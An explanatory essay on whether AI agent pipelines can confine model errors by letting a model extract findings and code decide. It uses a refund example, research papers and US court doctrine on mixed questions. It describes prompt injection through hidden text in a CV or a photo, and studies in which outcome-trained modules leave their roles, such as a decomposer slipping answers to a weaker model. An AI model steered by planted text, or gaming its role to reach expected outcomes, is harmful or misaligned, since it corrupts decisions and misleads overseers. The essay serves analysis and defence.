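# Can perception be separated from judgment in AI agent pipelines?

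## What it means to let a model observe and a rule decide

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as answering customers, checking invoices or filling in forms. Many of these tasks end in a decision that a written policy governs, such as a shop's refund terms, a fee schedule or a nationality law. The developer can put the policy in the model's instructions and let the model decide, or build a *split pipeline*. In a split pipeline, the model only reads what ordinary code cannot, such as letters, photographs and screens, and reports what it finds. The developer writes the policy as code, and that code makes the decision.

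Letting a model observe and a rule decide is appealing because language models make mistakes that are usually as fluent as their correct answers. The *confinement claim* is that if the model only reports observations, its mistakes should all appear in the list of reported values, where somebody can check them. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) makes a strong form of this claim about a system for pricing travel orders. The model extracts information and picks among fixed options, while a deterministic engine (code that always gives the same output for the same input) does all the arithmetic. The paper credits this boundary with eliminating "numeric hallucination", meaning numbers that a model makes up.

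That is right for the arithmetic, but if a model misreads twelve travellers as two, the engine will correctly calculate the price for the wrong number of people. The designers seem to expect such errors, since they let human operators override the system at three levels. So it is still unclear whether splitting the pipeline confines a model's errors or just moves them into the fact-finding.

### From a customer's message to a refund

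Suppose a shop's agent automatically refunds an item when four conditions are met: it was delivered within the last 30 days, it cost at most $200, it arrived damaged, and the customer did not cause the damage. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and attaches a photograph.

The message, the photograph and the shop's order record are the input. A model, the *extractor*, reads them and fills in a form. Each slot in the form is a *field* with a fixed type: a date for the delivery, an amount for the price, true or false for the two questions about damage. The extractor cannot add a field of its own or put a paragraph where a date belongs. Next comes an *acceptance check*, which is ordinary code that determines whether each reported value may count. A value that passes becomes a *finding*. The findings go to the *decision rule*, which here fits on a few lines:

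```
refund =  days since delivery <= 30
     and  price <= $200
     and  arrived damaged
     and  not damaged by customer
```

If the result is true, the agent pays. If it is false, no automatic refund goes out.

Some of these fields may not need a model. *FormalJudge* (2026), a design for overseeing AI agents, uses plain code to read data that is already structured, such as numbers and category labels. It calls a model only for the remaining yes-or-no questions and combines the answers in Dafny, a programming language whose programs a computer can prove correct. In the shop, code could take the price and delivery date from the order record, and the extractor would read them only when they arrive as text, such as in a carrier's email.

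The date and the price are *basic facts*, which someone who had never heard of the refund policy could establish. To fill in "arrived damaged", the extractor has to decide whether a scratch on the underside counts, or a crushed box around a perfect kettle, and the rule contains no standard of damage to apply. "Damaged by customer" also requires it to identify a cause, and perhaps to assign blame, if the customer slit the parcel open with a knife. These two are *evaluative fields*. They resemble what lawyers call mixed questions, which are about whether the established facts meet a legal standard. Although the form accepts only true or false, the extractor has to do some of the deciding to choose between them.

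The separation can go quite far in practice. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of doctors' bills between code and a model. The code settles which edition of the fee catalogue applies, whether the bill exceeds a maximum quantity and whether two billed items exclude each other. For each item, the model reports whether the treatment record supports it under the catalogue's requirements, contradicts it or lacks required information. The division is clean and the code's share is mechanical, but the model is left with nearly everything that a human auditor would call judgment.

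### The Model as Sensor pattern

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) gives the most explicit version of the split pipeline. It catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with a rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. In the first pattern, "Model as Sensor", the model reads text and proposes facts, and a rule determines whether each proposal becomes a fact.

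Their reason is a division of labour. Models are good at perception, language and ambiguity, so the model gets those. Rules get whatever an organisation must be able to guarantee, audit or explain. The rules also start every exchange, a direction that Handschuh and colleagues chose for the sake of accountability. Five conditions hold across the whole catalogue:

- The engine never runs model-written code unchecked.
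- Every model answer goes into the record with its date, prompt, model and inputs.
- Rules derive each decision.
- A statement counts on evidence that rules can check, never on the model's stated confidence.
- Different kinds of failure stay distinct in the record.

The printed example is a one-line contract between Beta GmbH, "the Provider", and Acme AG, "the Customer", under Swiss law. A rule detects that the document is unread and issues a request. A *host*, a separate program beside the engine, sends the text to the model with an instruction to report each statement as a row containing a slot (customer, provider or governing law), a value, and a quote copied word for word. The host then searches the contract for each quote and records whether it occurs. The result enters the engine as a *receipt*, a dated record of the model's answer and the host's measurements. An acceptance rule runs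 only after this step. It accepts a statement if the host found the quote and if a contract is the kind of document that can make such a statement.

The acceptance rule tests only whether a statement is admissible, not whether it is true. In the example, the only statements allowed from a contract are those naming the customer and the provider. If the model correctly reports that Swiss law governs the agreement and supports this with an exact quote, the rule still rejects the statement and records the reason.

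A value can also be missing for reasons other than rejection. If the model never mentions a provider, the provider stays *unknown*. If the call times out or the reply is malformed, the document counts as unread, and the host's error message stays in the record. A shop needs these distinctions too. Otherwise, "arrived damaged: false" could mean either that the model saw no damage or that it never answered. Hölter and colleagues do the same for medical bills. They change a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" to "incomplete" if it lacks a verbatim quote from the record, and an incomplete item can never lead to approval of the bill. They keep the model's original verdict next to the downgraded one so that a reviewer can see what the check changed.

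Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot catch a plausible wrong value that passes every measurable test. Suppose the extractor swaps the parties in their contract and reports Beta GmbH as the customer, quoting "Beta GmbH (the Provider) and Acme AG (the Customer)". The quote occurs in the text and the slot is permitted. The value also occurs inside the quote, which the host can measure, though the printed acceptance rule does not use this test. The false finding therefore passes with a genuine quotation as its evidence.

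For such cases Handschuh and colleagues recommend a second reader, either a person or a cross-check. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) measured how much a second reader helps. Its system acts on a model's answer only if it agrees with one or two further answers, from a differently worded prompt or a model of another family. In tests on 6,000 questions, the strict version of this gate let the system handle 70% of items unattended, but the system still acted on 16% of the errors. The gate is a useful filter, but it can miss an error when the readers misread an item in the same way.

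Photographs are harder to check than contracts because a picture of a kettle contains no text for the host to find. Handschuh and colleagues mention other measurable checks, such as a closed list of permitted values or a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the source file. These show that the answer has the right form and which file the model read, but not whether the model described the lid correctly. The customer's message does contain words to quote, but a verbatim "it was cracked when I opened the box" proves only that the customer wrote it. The acceptance check in the refund example is therefore weakest on the two fields that call for judgment. The catalogue advises against using the pattern when the decision itself is what nobody knows, and an evaluative field comes close to that.

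### Four claims in one

People who recommend split pipelines tend to promise several things at once, and a pipeline can deliver one without the others. It helps to examine each part of the confinement claim separately.

*Repeatability* means that the same findings always produce the same decision. This is nearly guaranteed because the decision rule is ordinary code. It doesn't cover whether the same photograph always produces the same findings. Chejarla could replay every decision from its record but could not reproduce the model's answers, which came from a hosted service. Handschuh and colleagues deal with this by storing each answer and reusing it for identical requests until somebody asks for a fresh one. An auditor can then re-run last month's refund decision exactly, but a customer who sends a second, slightly different photo of the same kettle may still get a different result.

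*Traceability* means that someone can follow a wrong decision back to a named finding or a named rule. A model that decides alone can produce an explanation, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper's system tests eligibility under legislation, and its engine shows which constraints it evaluated, on which values, and which failed. The link between each rule and a clause of the law is less reliable, because a model supplies the citations. When a citation is missing or invalid, the system falls back on textual similarity, which sometimes picks a neighbouring clause.

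Careless construction can break the trail. Handschuh and colleagues describe a hackathon system in which a function in the host rewrote the model's verdicts before they reached the rules, and recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model. They call this a "Silent Rule Override". Another of their failure patterns, the "Decorative Check", is a test whose result is logged but not used by any rule. Even a sound trail ends at the finding. If the shop refunds an undamaged kettle, the record leads to "arrived damaged: true", but a person still has to look at the photo and decide what counts as damage.

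*Accuracy* means that the pipeline makes fewer wrong decisions than a model deciding alone. The first two claims don't imply this, because a pipeline could repeat the same errors and document each one. Handschuh and colleagues report cases in which a model alone did as well as the combination or better.

*Security* means that outsiders can change the decision only by changing the facts. The main threat to it is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider places text or images in a model's input to change what the model does or reports. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article's example is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This works because developers put their own instructions and outside material into a single prompt,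 and a language model, which just predicts the next piece of text, has no built-in boundary between the two. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. In *direct* injection, the user types the malicious instruction. The CV is a case of *indirect* injection, in which an outside source gains illegitimate influence over an agent working for an honest user, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it. Agents that only extract data are also exposed, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts tools that collect product details from shop listings among the vulnerable web agents. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year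 running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few incidents are on record.

Splitting the pipeline protects against one kind of attack. A customer who hides "approve this refund" in a photograph gains nothing directly, since the form has no field for approval and the extractor cannot make payments. David C recommends this sort of protection, a deterministic limit on what the system can do whatever the model outputs. But if the hidden text gets the extractor to report "arrived damaged: true" instead, the decision rule will reliably approve the refund. David C also cites a rule of thumb from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's material should have no more privileges than that party. The refund agent only partly meets this standard, because the model that reads what customers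 send can fill in the damage field, which the shop would never let customers do themselves.

Some attacks need no injection. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes fraudsters who claim refunds on Vinted, Amazon and the French retailer Fnac with AI-made pictures of damaged goods. An extractor that reads such a picture perfectly still reports a false finding. A human clerk would often do the same, so forgery should not count against split pipelines in particular. Still, the security claim, taken literally, is too strong for any system that decides on evidence from an interested party. A fairer test is whether outsiders can attack a split pipeline in any way that would not also work on a careful clerk.

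Forgery is relevant to how much a shop should automate. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a man in Hunan province who used AI to fake photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds on goods worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the fruit. A court convicted him of fraud. The orders averaged roughly 160 yuan, far below $200, so a price limit like the one in the refund example would have stopped none of them. In the same report, the law professor Wu Shenkuo suggests that platforms let software do the first review of small, ordinary claims and send frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders to a person. A check on claim frequency would probably have caught the fruit seller, but the shop's four-part rule has no field for it.

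## How errors in the findings pass through a fixed rule

Let F be the true facts of a refund claim, R the decision rule, and x the message, photograph and order record. The correct decision is D = R(F). The pipeline has no direct access to F, so its extractor E turns x into findings E(x), and applying the rule to them gives the decision R(E(x)).

If R is right and every finding matches the facts, the two decisions must agree, so a wrong decision requires at least one wrong finding. This part of the confinement claim follows from logic alone and holds for any extractor. But a wrong finding doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the kettle cost $40 and the extractor reports $45, the decision stays the same because both prices are under the $200 limit. A wrong finding changes the decision only when R gives one answer for the true values and another for the reported ones.

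It is easy to overlook the condition that R is right. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had one model translate written policies into logic programs and then tried four others as extractors. On airline baggage fees, the four pipelines got between 61% and 100% of cases right, but on income tax all four got 31%. Extractors of such different quality are unlikely to tie by chance, so the fault is probably in the tax program or the form that they shared. The paper mentions known gaps in some of the translations. Checking the findings would not reveal an error like that. But suppose that the shop's four-line rule is right.

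### The refund rule in numbers

Say the extractor puts the delivery date on the correct side of the 30-day limit in 99% of claims, and the price on the correct side of $200 in 99%. On the evaluative fields it does worse, with 92% for "arrived damaged" and 90% for "damaged by customer". These figures are invented. Assume also that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, and symmetric, so that the extractor turns true into false as often as false into true. All four findings are then right in

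0.99 × 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

or about 81% of claims. Nearly one claim in five contains a wrong finding. How often that produces a wrong decision depends on the claim:

| The claim in truth | Wrong decision | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | Refused | 1 − 0.81 ≈ 19% |
| Fails only "arrived damaged" | Approved | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.08 × 0.90 ≈ 7% |
| Fails only "not damaged by customer" | Approved | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.10 ≈ 9% |
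| Fails both evaluative conditions | Approved | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.08 × 0.10 ≈ 0.8% |

When a rule joins its conditions with "and", errors in the findings tend to cause refusals. Any single mistake makes the rule refuse a valid claim, but it approves an invalid claim only if the extractor errs on exactly the conditions that the claim fails. The rule therefore protects the shop's money fairly well, while most of the harm from errors falls on honest customers.

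The pattern reverses when the rule joins the conditions with "or". If the shop paid whenever either evaluative condition held, wrongly marking one as met would be enough to approve a claim that met neither. The chance of a wrong approval would rise from 0.8% to about 17%, even with the extractor's accuracy unchanged in every field.

The symmetry assumption matters just as much. If 92% of claimants really did receive damaged goods, an extractor that ignored the photograph and always reported "arrived damaged: true" would still be right 92% of the time, as before. But it would approve 88% of the claims that fail only on damage, instead of 7%. A developer therefore needs two error rates for each field, one for false positives and one for false negatives.

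### When errors come together

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, since one model reads the same message and photograph for both evaluative fields. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026) gives a weaker result that doesn't require independence. It considers rules that authorise an agent's actions partly from facts found only in documents, such as whether a change ticket records an approval. The chance that the extractor changes the decision is at most the sum of the fields' error rates, counting "unknown" as an error, because the decision can change only if at least one field is wrong or unknown.

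For the refund rule the sum is 1 + 1 + 8 + 10 = 20%, just above the 19% in the table, so correlation between errors can do little extra harm to valid claims. The share of claims with four correct findings ranges from 80%, if errors never coincide, to 90%, if they coincide as much as possible. Longer forms are a greater concern. *PASC* (2026) gives the probability that K components are all right as (1 − α)^K, if each errs independently with probability α. Ten fields at 95% each would all be right only 60% of the time.

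Correlated errors are harmful when a claim should fail two conditions. Besanson constructs a case in which two conditions are both false and the extractor misreads either both or neither. Testing one field at a time would suggest that the rule is safe, since no single error can produce an approval, but the rule approves whenever both errors occur. In the shop, if every misreading of "arrived damaged" came with a misreading of "damaged by customer", the 0.8% in the table would become nearly 8%.

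There is some evidence that one cue can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a line that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a business model shifted language models' ratings of it by 12 to 13 percentage points. Psychologists call this a *halo effect* in human raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that models marking essays show more halo than trained human markers, but its authors consider the question unresolved.

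An obvious precaution is to ask about one field at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for this reason. But separate questions can't help much if the photograph itself is misleading. A second model isn't a fully independent reader either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

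Errors can also repeat across cases. *Plant Memory* (2026) tested a model on about 400 synthetic maintenance orders. The model took the work type "Preventive" literally and classified wear failures as planned work. Letting the model's readings override those of hand-written extraction rules removed 99 failure events and cut diagnostic accuracy from 82.1% to 75.0%. This one misunderstanding removed a whole class of events, whereas random mistakes might have partly cancelled out in the totals.

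### When someone chooses the case

All of these percentages are averages across claims, but a dishonest customer doesn't choose claims at random. If a certain photo of a shadow on a lid always makes the extractor report a crack, the customer can use it every time, and the field's accuracy across all claims will hardly change. Even without such a photo, a customer who can submit a bad claim ten times, with new photos each time, has about an even chance of at least one wrong approval if each attempt independently has a 7% chance.

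The attacker also chooses which field to corrupt. Someone whose $40 kettle arrived intact last week already meets three of the four conditions and only needs to corrupt the finding about damage. Even 99% accuracy on dates and prices doesn't make this harder.

Because R is ordinary code, a developer can at least list in advance which refusals a misreading could turn into approvals. The refund rule has four true-or-false conditions, so a claim can fail in 15 ways, and misreading one or both of the evaluative fields could turn three of those into approvals. Besanson ran the same kind of count on a much larger rule in which a model supplied two fields. That rule should refuse 20,040 possible situations, and misreading those fields could turn 4,029 of them, about a fifth, into approvals.

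Besanson also tested two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model called Jev that returns only scores, on synthetic records. Besanson randomly damaged some of the records by deleting a statement or adding a comment that contradicted one. Only 13 of 21,000 test decisions changed from "deny" to "allow", and all 13 came from three records with a contradictory comment. In one of these records, an approval had expired, so the correct decision was to deny. The comment said that the approval log was empty, Jev scored the record as having no approval, and the rule happened to allow that combination of findings.

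This is reassuring about accidental errors. At the highest noise level in the first experiment, Jev's rate of wrongful approvals was 1 in 700, against an estimated ceiling of 10.6%. But the ceiling holds only if the extractor errs no more often on new documents than on the ones Besanson used to measure it, and an attacker would try to break that assumption. The three records are a fair model of such an attack, because each contained a false statement that the extractor reported faithfully.

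### What the form leaves out

The formula D = R(F) is adequate only if F contains everything relevant to the decision. Suppose the customer adds that the kettle gave her an electric shock. A clerk reading her message would phone someone about it. But the form has no field for this, so even if all four findings are accurate, the rule will process the refund as usual and nobody at the shop will learn that it is selling dangerous kettles.

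Some designs lose less information than others. Handschuh and colleagues keep the rejected statement about Swiss law in the record, whereas a fact that the model had no field for is not recorded. The shop could add a field for "anything else that matters" and send claims that use it to a person, though the extractor would again be judging what matters.

The form also discards the extractor's uncertainty. A true-or-false field records "true" whether the extractor puts the probability of damage at 0.51 or 0.99. The loss grows when several fields are uncertain. If the extractor gives each of the four conditions a probability of 0.8, each one rounds to "true" and the shop pays. But if those probabilities are accurate and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the claim probably fails at least one. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026),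 a survey, describes the general danger that a system commits to an early result based on weak evidence and later steps build on it.

One remedy is to pass the probabilities on to the rule. *OrLog* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours the word "True" over "False" for each condition and feeds the result into a logic program that calculates with probabilities. This works well only if the scores are calibrated, so that a condition scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being true. In Besanson's tests, both models' scores were informative but not calibrated.

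Besanson instead uses separate test documents to set two thresholds per value, which turn scores into true, false or unknown. This is in tension with the principle in Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue that a model's stated confidence should never decide whether a finding counts, although Besanson bases the thresholds on measured errors rather than taking the score at face value. When unknowns went to a person instead of counting as refusals, the share of Jev's automatic decisions that were wrong fell from 10.7% to 1.7% on the noisiest records, but Jev decided only 60% of cases. Haiku's error rate fell from 14.7% to about 1.8%, and it decided 41%. Jev's one wrongful approval in that experiment remained because the misleading comment had produced a high score.

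### Findings that carry more than their names

Machine-learning researchers have studied a close relative of the split pipeline since 2020, the *concept bottleneck model*. One network scores an image for concepts with human names, such as "black wings", and a second predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, from those scores. In 2021 researchers noticed that the scores could carry information that had nothing to do with the names. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the usual definition of this *leakage*. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it and Y the final answer. Leakage about the answer occurs when

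I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. In words, the reported concept predicts the answer better than the real concept would.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify the person as male. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. It can also appear as a plainly wrong label. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) examined a system that detects pain in sheep from their faces. On twelve test images, the system described six of eleven noses as an "extended V", although the human annotation for each was "shallow U". All six errors were on sheep that the system classed as free of pain, and each made that classification more likely.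 The network had learned a real visual cue for the absence of pain but gave it the wrong label.

Leakage usually requires a second network that can learn to treat 0.62 differently from 0.67. A refund agent's hand-written rule cannot learn such distinctions, and a true-or-false field can carry little extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) does report leakage with values of 0 and 1, but it is weaker. Fixed rules and narrow fields are therefore an advantage of split pipelines, which a developer loses by replacing the rule with a model that learns from past refunds.

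Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a set of bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed channels reached 73.3%, recognised the 22 concepts about equally well, and still responded properly when somebody corrected one. The argument is good for identifying birds but weaker for refunds, where a customer may demand the grounds for a refusal and an unnamed channel does not provide any. Still, the 26-point gap shows how much accuracy a short form can lose.

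### Right decisions through wrong findings

A *reasoning shortcut* is a failure in which a system learns to make correct decisions from wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's network learns only from whether the car should have stopped, it can learn to report every pedestrian as a red light, because the car has to stop in both cases. Testing the car's decisions under this rule won't reveal the error. But if engineers then add a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it will drive at pedestrians in an emergency because it has classified them as red lights.

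This happens because the rule treats two concepts alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. The refund rule treats its two evaluative conditions, "arrived damaged" and "not damaged by customer", alike because it requires both to be true. An extractor that swapped their values would therefore produce exactly the same refunds. For an undamaged kettle, the first condition is false and the second is true, so the swapped record would show that the kettle arrived damaged and that the customer broke it. The shop would still be right to refuse the refund, but if it later used the first field to bill the carrier for breakages, it would bill for kettles that arrived undamaged.

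A refusal gives a learning extractor especially little information, because it is consistent with 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions, whereas an approval means that all four held. Marconato and colleagues report that these systems tend to be very confident in concepts they have learned badly, so confidence is little help in finding the mistakes.

An extractor that only follows a prompt has not been trained to make the rule give the right answer, which removes one source of error. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared a prompted Gemini model with a specially trained extractor on a task in which a fixed program names a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. In cases where the trained extractor led to the right plant and Gemini did not, human reviewers judged the trained extractor wrong about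 the leaf's edge 59% of the time and about its shape 60% of the time. It had apparently learned to report whatever made the program give the right name. Prompted models still misread images, and Marconato and colleagues leave open whether they have shortcuts of their own.

### Tuning the extractor on outcomes

The pressure returns as soon as a developer tunes a prompted model on final decisions. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained two small systems this way. In one, a reader module had to answer questions from a retrieved passage. Training made the system more accurate overall, but the reader learned to answer from memory. When the passage was swapped for one that implied the opposite answer, the reader followed it 54% of the time, down from 86% before training. A reader that ignored the passage would have scored 51%.

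In the other system, one model was supposed to break a question into parts for a weaker model to answer. Over time, the share of its questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. When Cao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the assigned role, 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Neither system had a fixed decision rule, so these figures don't apply directly to pipelines that do. But an extractor in front of a fixed rule could also report values that lead to the expected decision instead of the values in the document.

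Outcome training can also fail to improve perception. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, trained models to solve Sudoku and graph-colouring puzzles from pictures. Reward for a correct final answer correlated strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) but only weakly with correct reading of the picture (0.34 to 0.43). Adding a separate reward for reading the picture correctly raised overall accuracy by up to 6 points. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that perception errors were almost as frequent after outcome training as before.

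This problem can arise without any training. Cao and colleagues point out that tools that automatically rewrite prompts to improve final results don't score whether each part does its own job. A shop employee does the same thing by hand when they keep rewording the damage question until the refunds match last year's.

The most direct protection is to score the extractor on its findings as well as the refunds, which means paying people to label a sample of claims field by field. That is straightforward for dates and prices, but it may not be for the evaluative fields. In the leaf study, people judging texture from a photograph agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

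## How courts divide questions of fact from questions of law

Courts dealt with evaluative fields long before AI agents existed. In any lawsuit, someone has to decide what happened, what the law requires, and whether the events meet that requirement. Lawyers usually call the last of these a *mixed question of law and fact*. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (Newman, 2026), an American appeals judge in his 54th year on the federal bench traces the phrase back to 1807 and finds it in more than 10,000 federal opinions. He also finds that judges still disagree about what it means, who should answer such a question, and how closely a higher court should check the answer.

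### Who decides, and who can overrule them

In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge decides what the law is. Either could then apply the law to the facts, but the judge usually explains the law in fairly general terms and leaves the jury to apply it. When there is no jury, the judge does all three.

The losing side can appeal, and the label on a question then affects how hard the higher court will look at the answer. Lawyers call this the *standard of review*. Three standards come up again and again in American federal cases:

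| Standard | What the higher court asks | Usual subject |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | What is the right answer? | Questions of law |
| Clear error | Are we firmly convinced that the judge below made a mistake? | A trial judge's findings of fact |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person have reached this conclusion from this evidence? | A government agency's findings of fact |

The difference between the last two is subtle, and both leave a debatable answer in place.

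Suppose the dispute about the kettle went to court, and the trial judge decided that a scratch on the underside was not damage. If that is a question of law, the appeal judges decide it for themselves. If it is a question of fact, they will probably let the answer stand even if they would have answered differently. The classification can therefore determine whether a mistake is corrected, which is why people spend years litigating it.

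This is a problem for the confinement claim, because appeals courts check findings of fact the least. They defer to the trial judge, who heard the witnesses and knows the record best. An extractor usually has no such advantage, since a reviewer can open the same photograph and the same email. A team that deferred to its extractor anyway would leave more of the extractor's mistakes uncaught.

### What remains when the facts and the law are settled

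The standard definition of a mixed question comes from a footnote in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982). Black workers at an Alabama railway-car factory had sued over a seniority system under which most employees who changed departments lost their seniority. Federal law allowed such a system unless its effects came from an intention to discriminate. The trial court found no such intention, but the appeals court called intent an "ultimate fact", reviewed the evidence itself and found the opposite.

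The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the rule on appeals made no distinction between ultimate facts and lesser ones, and that whether the people behind the system had actually meant to discriminate was a pure question of fact. In a footnote, the Court contrasted this with a mixed question, in which the parties admit the facts or the court has established them, nobody disputes the rule, and the issue is whether the facts satisfy it. The Court left open how appeals courts should review mixed questions.

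The distinction helps sort the fields of a form into factual and evaluative ones, regardless of how much depends on each. If everyone agrees that a kettle has a two-centimetre scratch and that the shop refunds items that "arrived damaged", whether the scratch counts as damage is a mixed question. Whether the customer dropped the kettle is a question of fact, even though the entire refund may depend on it.

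Newman adds that "mixed" is a poor word for this, because a careful judge can still separate the factual and legal parts, unlike the gin and vermouth in a martini (hence his title).

In his *Pullman-Standard* dissent, Justice Marshall argued that the usual deference to a trial court's findings was unnecessary because the court had relied entirely on documents. The majority read the rule requiring deference as covering all findings of fact. That is defensible for a court, since someone has to make the final decision and appeals are expensive. But when a shop decides who should check its extractor, Marshall's argument seems the better one, because the extractor reads only documents and pictures.

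Three years later, in *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the opposite label to a question that sounds just as factual, whether a confession was voluntary. A man had confessed to murder after a 58-minute interrogation at a New Jersey police barracks. The Court held that voluntariness was a legal question, which federal judges had to answer independently of the state courts. It relied partly on precedent and the history of the statute, but it also had practical reasons. Judging the credibility and demeanour of witnesses was not crucial to the answer, and the police had obtained the confession behind closed doors, so no trial judge had watched it happen.

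In the same case, the Court admitted that choosing between the labels "is sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis", a remark that Newman quotes. That is, judges sometimes choose the label according to who they think should answer the question.

### A $2.76 million claim for $5,000

The fullest worked example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge was a company with a single owner, MBP Equity Partners. When it filed for bankruptcy in 2011, it owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and MBP $2.76 million. It proposed a plan that would have reduced both debts, and the bank rejected it.

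A bankruptcy court can approve a plan over one creditor's objection only if another affected class of creditors accepts it, and the votes of "insiders" don't count. MBP owned the debtor, so it was clearly an insider and needed someone else to hold its claim and vote yes. Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on MBP's board and was an officer of Lakeridge, offered the claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000, less than 0.2% of its face value. Rabkin bought it and accepted the plan.

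Bartlett and Rabkin were also in a romantic relationship. U.S. Bank argued that Rabkin was an insider too.

The bankruptcy statute lists some insiders, such as directors and officers, but courts treat the list as incomplete. The appeals court in this case used a test with two conditions for people who are not on it:

```
insider =  relationship as close as a listed insider's
      and  deal not at arm's length
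```

The test is met only if all its conditions hold, so a finding that the deal was at arm's length clears the buyer, however close the relationship.

Kagan first set aside what the parties agreed on. Choosing the test was a question of law for the appeals court, which owed the bankruptcy judge no deference on it. The Supreme Court took the test as given. A higher court could reject the judge's findings of basic fact, which Kagan describes as who did what, when or where, how or why, only for clear error. The judge had found that Bartlett and Rabkin lived in separate homes and managed their money separately, and that Rabkin bought the claim as a speculative investment.

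The remaining question was whether these facts added up to a deal at arm's length. U.S. Bank said the test was so general that applying it meant making law, which is a job for appeals courts. Lakeridge and the federal government said the answer depended on the details of this one sale. The Court thought each side had described a real kind of mixed question. Appeals courts should normally decide a mixed question afresh when answering it means working out principles that later cases will need, and defer to the lower court when it means weighing evidence and deciding whom to believe. So the standard of review depends on whether answering the question "entails primarily legal or factual work".

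To decide which kind of question this was, Kagan narrowed it in steps. Under the test, whether Rabkin was an insider depended on whether he had bought the claim at arm's length. By the dictionary definition, that depended on whether he and MBP had dealt with each other as strangers would. Kagan called this last question "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". She also found that hardly any legal work was left, since courts had used the idea of an arm's-length deal for decades without needing to elaborate on it, and another appellate ruling would give later judges little guidance. All nine justices agreed that review should be for clear error.

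Newman traces the rationale for this idea to an earlier appeals-court opinion, written by William Norris in 1984, about a police search without a warrant. Norris would treat a question as factual if the answer draws on experience of how people behave, and as legal if it requires judgment about the values behind the law. On the refund form, "damaged by customer" combines both kinds of question. A model that has read a great deal about parcels may be good at the factual one, which is whether a cut in the cardboard looks like it was made by someone opening the parcel. The other is whether the shop should blame a customer for opening a parcel with a knife, which is a policy question that nobody at the shop has decided.

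### The right reviewer and the right answer

The arm's-length question in *Lakeridge* required judgment. Nobody can observe that two people dealt with each other as strangers would. The bankruptcy judge had to weigh the separate finances against the romance, and the supposed investment against the fact that Bartlett had approached nobody else. In a pipeline, "arm's length: true" would be among the most demanding evaluative fields. The Court called the work factual because the bankruptcy judge was the best person to do it.

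Several justices doubted whether the judge was right to find that the deal was at arm's length. Justice Kennedy, who joined the opinion, wrote separately that there was "some room for doubt" about that finding, and that MBP's failure to look for other buyers could be a strong sign that the deal was not at arm's length. One of the three appeals judges had thought the finding wrong even under the deferential standard. The Supreme Court expressed no view on the finding because it had agreed to decide only which standard applied.

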